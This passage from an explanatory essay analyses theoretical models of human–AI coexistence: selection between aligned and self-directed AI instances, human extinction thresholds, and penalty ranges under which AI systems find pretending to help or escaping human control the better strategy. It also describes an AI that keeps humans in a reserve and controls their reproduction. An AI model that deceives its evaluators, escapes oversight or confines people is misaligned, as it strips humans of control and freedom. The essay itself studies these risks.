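People may die out even if some AI instances are aligned. In the model, aligned instances help the human population grow and self-directed ones shrink it, and both effects strengthen as the ratio of AI to people rises. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, more than half of all instances must be aligned for the human population to keep growing. The aligned share that is best for AI may be only 10 or 20 percent, far below that threshold. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

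An AI that cannot repair itself at all cannot drive people to extinction. As people decline, they can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI. Its harm to people then eases before they die out, though they may go through long declines.

Chance also affects the outcome. When a larger human population can restore more AI, population growth makes aligned behaviour more worthwhile, which leads to further growth, and decline has the opposite effect. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures struck. Within ten human generations, the aligned share rose above the level people needed in 52 percent of the simulations. In one simulation, people prospered after AI suffered five failures in the first generation, and in another they declined after it suffered only one. The five early failures held AI back while people were still building up their capacity to restore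 it.

Penalizing self-directed systems favors honest ones only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose that helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent, escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Honest systems then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Selfish systems grow faster under a weaker penalty, despite the risk of being caught. If the penalty is stronger, honest systems that are misjudged lose so much growth that pretending to help becomes the better strategy.

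Lo and Zhao don't test any of this against data, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They assume that instances of a lineage choose independently. If all instances acted together, selection would favour either complete alignment or none. They also assume the effects on human population growth and don't explain how AI would cause them.

To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. The aligned share was high enough for people in only 2.4 percent of them, even with AI unable to restore itself. Nobody knows how likely each combination is, so this figure is not the probability of coexistence. Using more favourable ranges for four of the values at once raised it to 99.7 percent. With the original ranges, adding a reward in normal times worth 20 percent of a system's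 usual growth raised it from 2.4 to 36.4 percent.

The model may underestimate human institutions. It treats the habit of checking AI as an inherited trait that spreads or disappears over generations, but a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. Its assumption about who restores AI after a failure may also be too favorable. The company that owns the system would usually do this, and it might choose the most profitable instances, whether or not they were good for people.

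Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches a somewhat similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, cooperation that benefits both sides is stable under moderate regulation, but too little can let one side dominate and too much can hold back development. Both papers are theoretical, so their agreement is weak evidence about what real AI systems would do.

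### Protection

If people had nothing to trade, no power to bargain with and no role in keeping AI running, they would have to rely on its goodwill. People have shown such goodwill towards whales, wolves and mountain gorillas, which could not demand it.

An AI might protect people for similar reasons. It would have learned from human writing, which often expresses concern for the weak, and developers can try to strengthen that concern in the AI. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to do this with current training methods. They also note that people are causing a mass extinction without intending to, even though many care about nature.

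Protecting people could take very little of a superintelligence's resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect sunlight throughout the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share. On this view, even a very slight concern for people might be enough for the AI to protect them.

People often fail to protect other species even when protection is cheap. Andrew Deutz and colleagues (2020) estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving nature in 2019, less than 0.2 percent of its economic output, and that halting nature's decline would take at least five times as much. Most people would like rare species to survive, but they want many other things more. An AI with a slight concern for people might treat them the same way, especially in its early years, when it would still need the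 Earth's land, metals and power stations.

Coexistence also depends on when the more capable side begins to protect the other. Conservation usually begins when a species has already become rare, as it did for whales, and that would have been too late for the moa and Steller's sea cow. If an AI came to care about people only after a century of expansion, there might be few people left to protect.

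Even successful conservation may not be what people would want for themselves. Conservationists mainly protect populations, and they consider a population of just over a thousand mountain gorillas encouraging. An AI that valued humanity in this way could keep a few thousand people in a reserve, treat their illnesses and decide how many children they had. The forum essay suggests that an AI might "farm" people in conditions that let them flourish more than they could by themselves. That would be coexistence, and the people might be healthy and comfortable, but they could not leave or change the arrangement.

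To avoid this, developers would need to make an AI care about individual people and their freedom, not only about the survival of the human species. The AI would also have to care enough to protect people even when doing so conflicted with its other goals.
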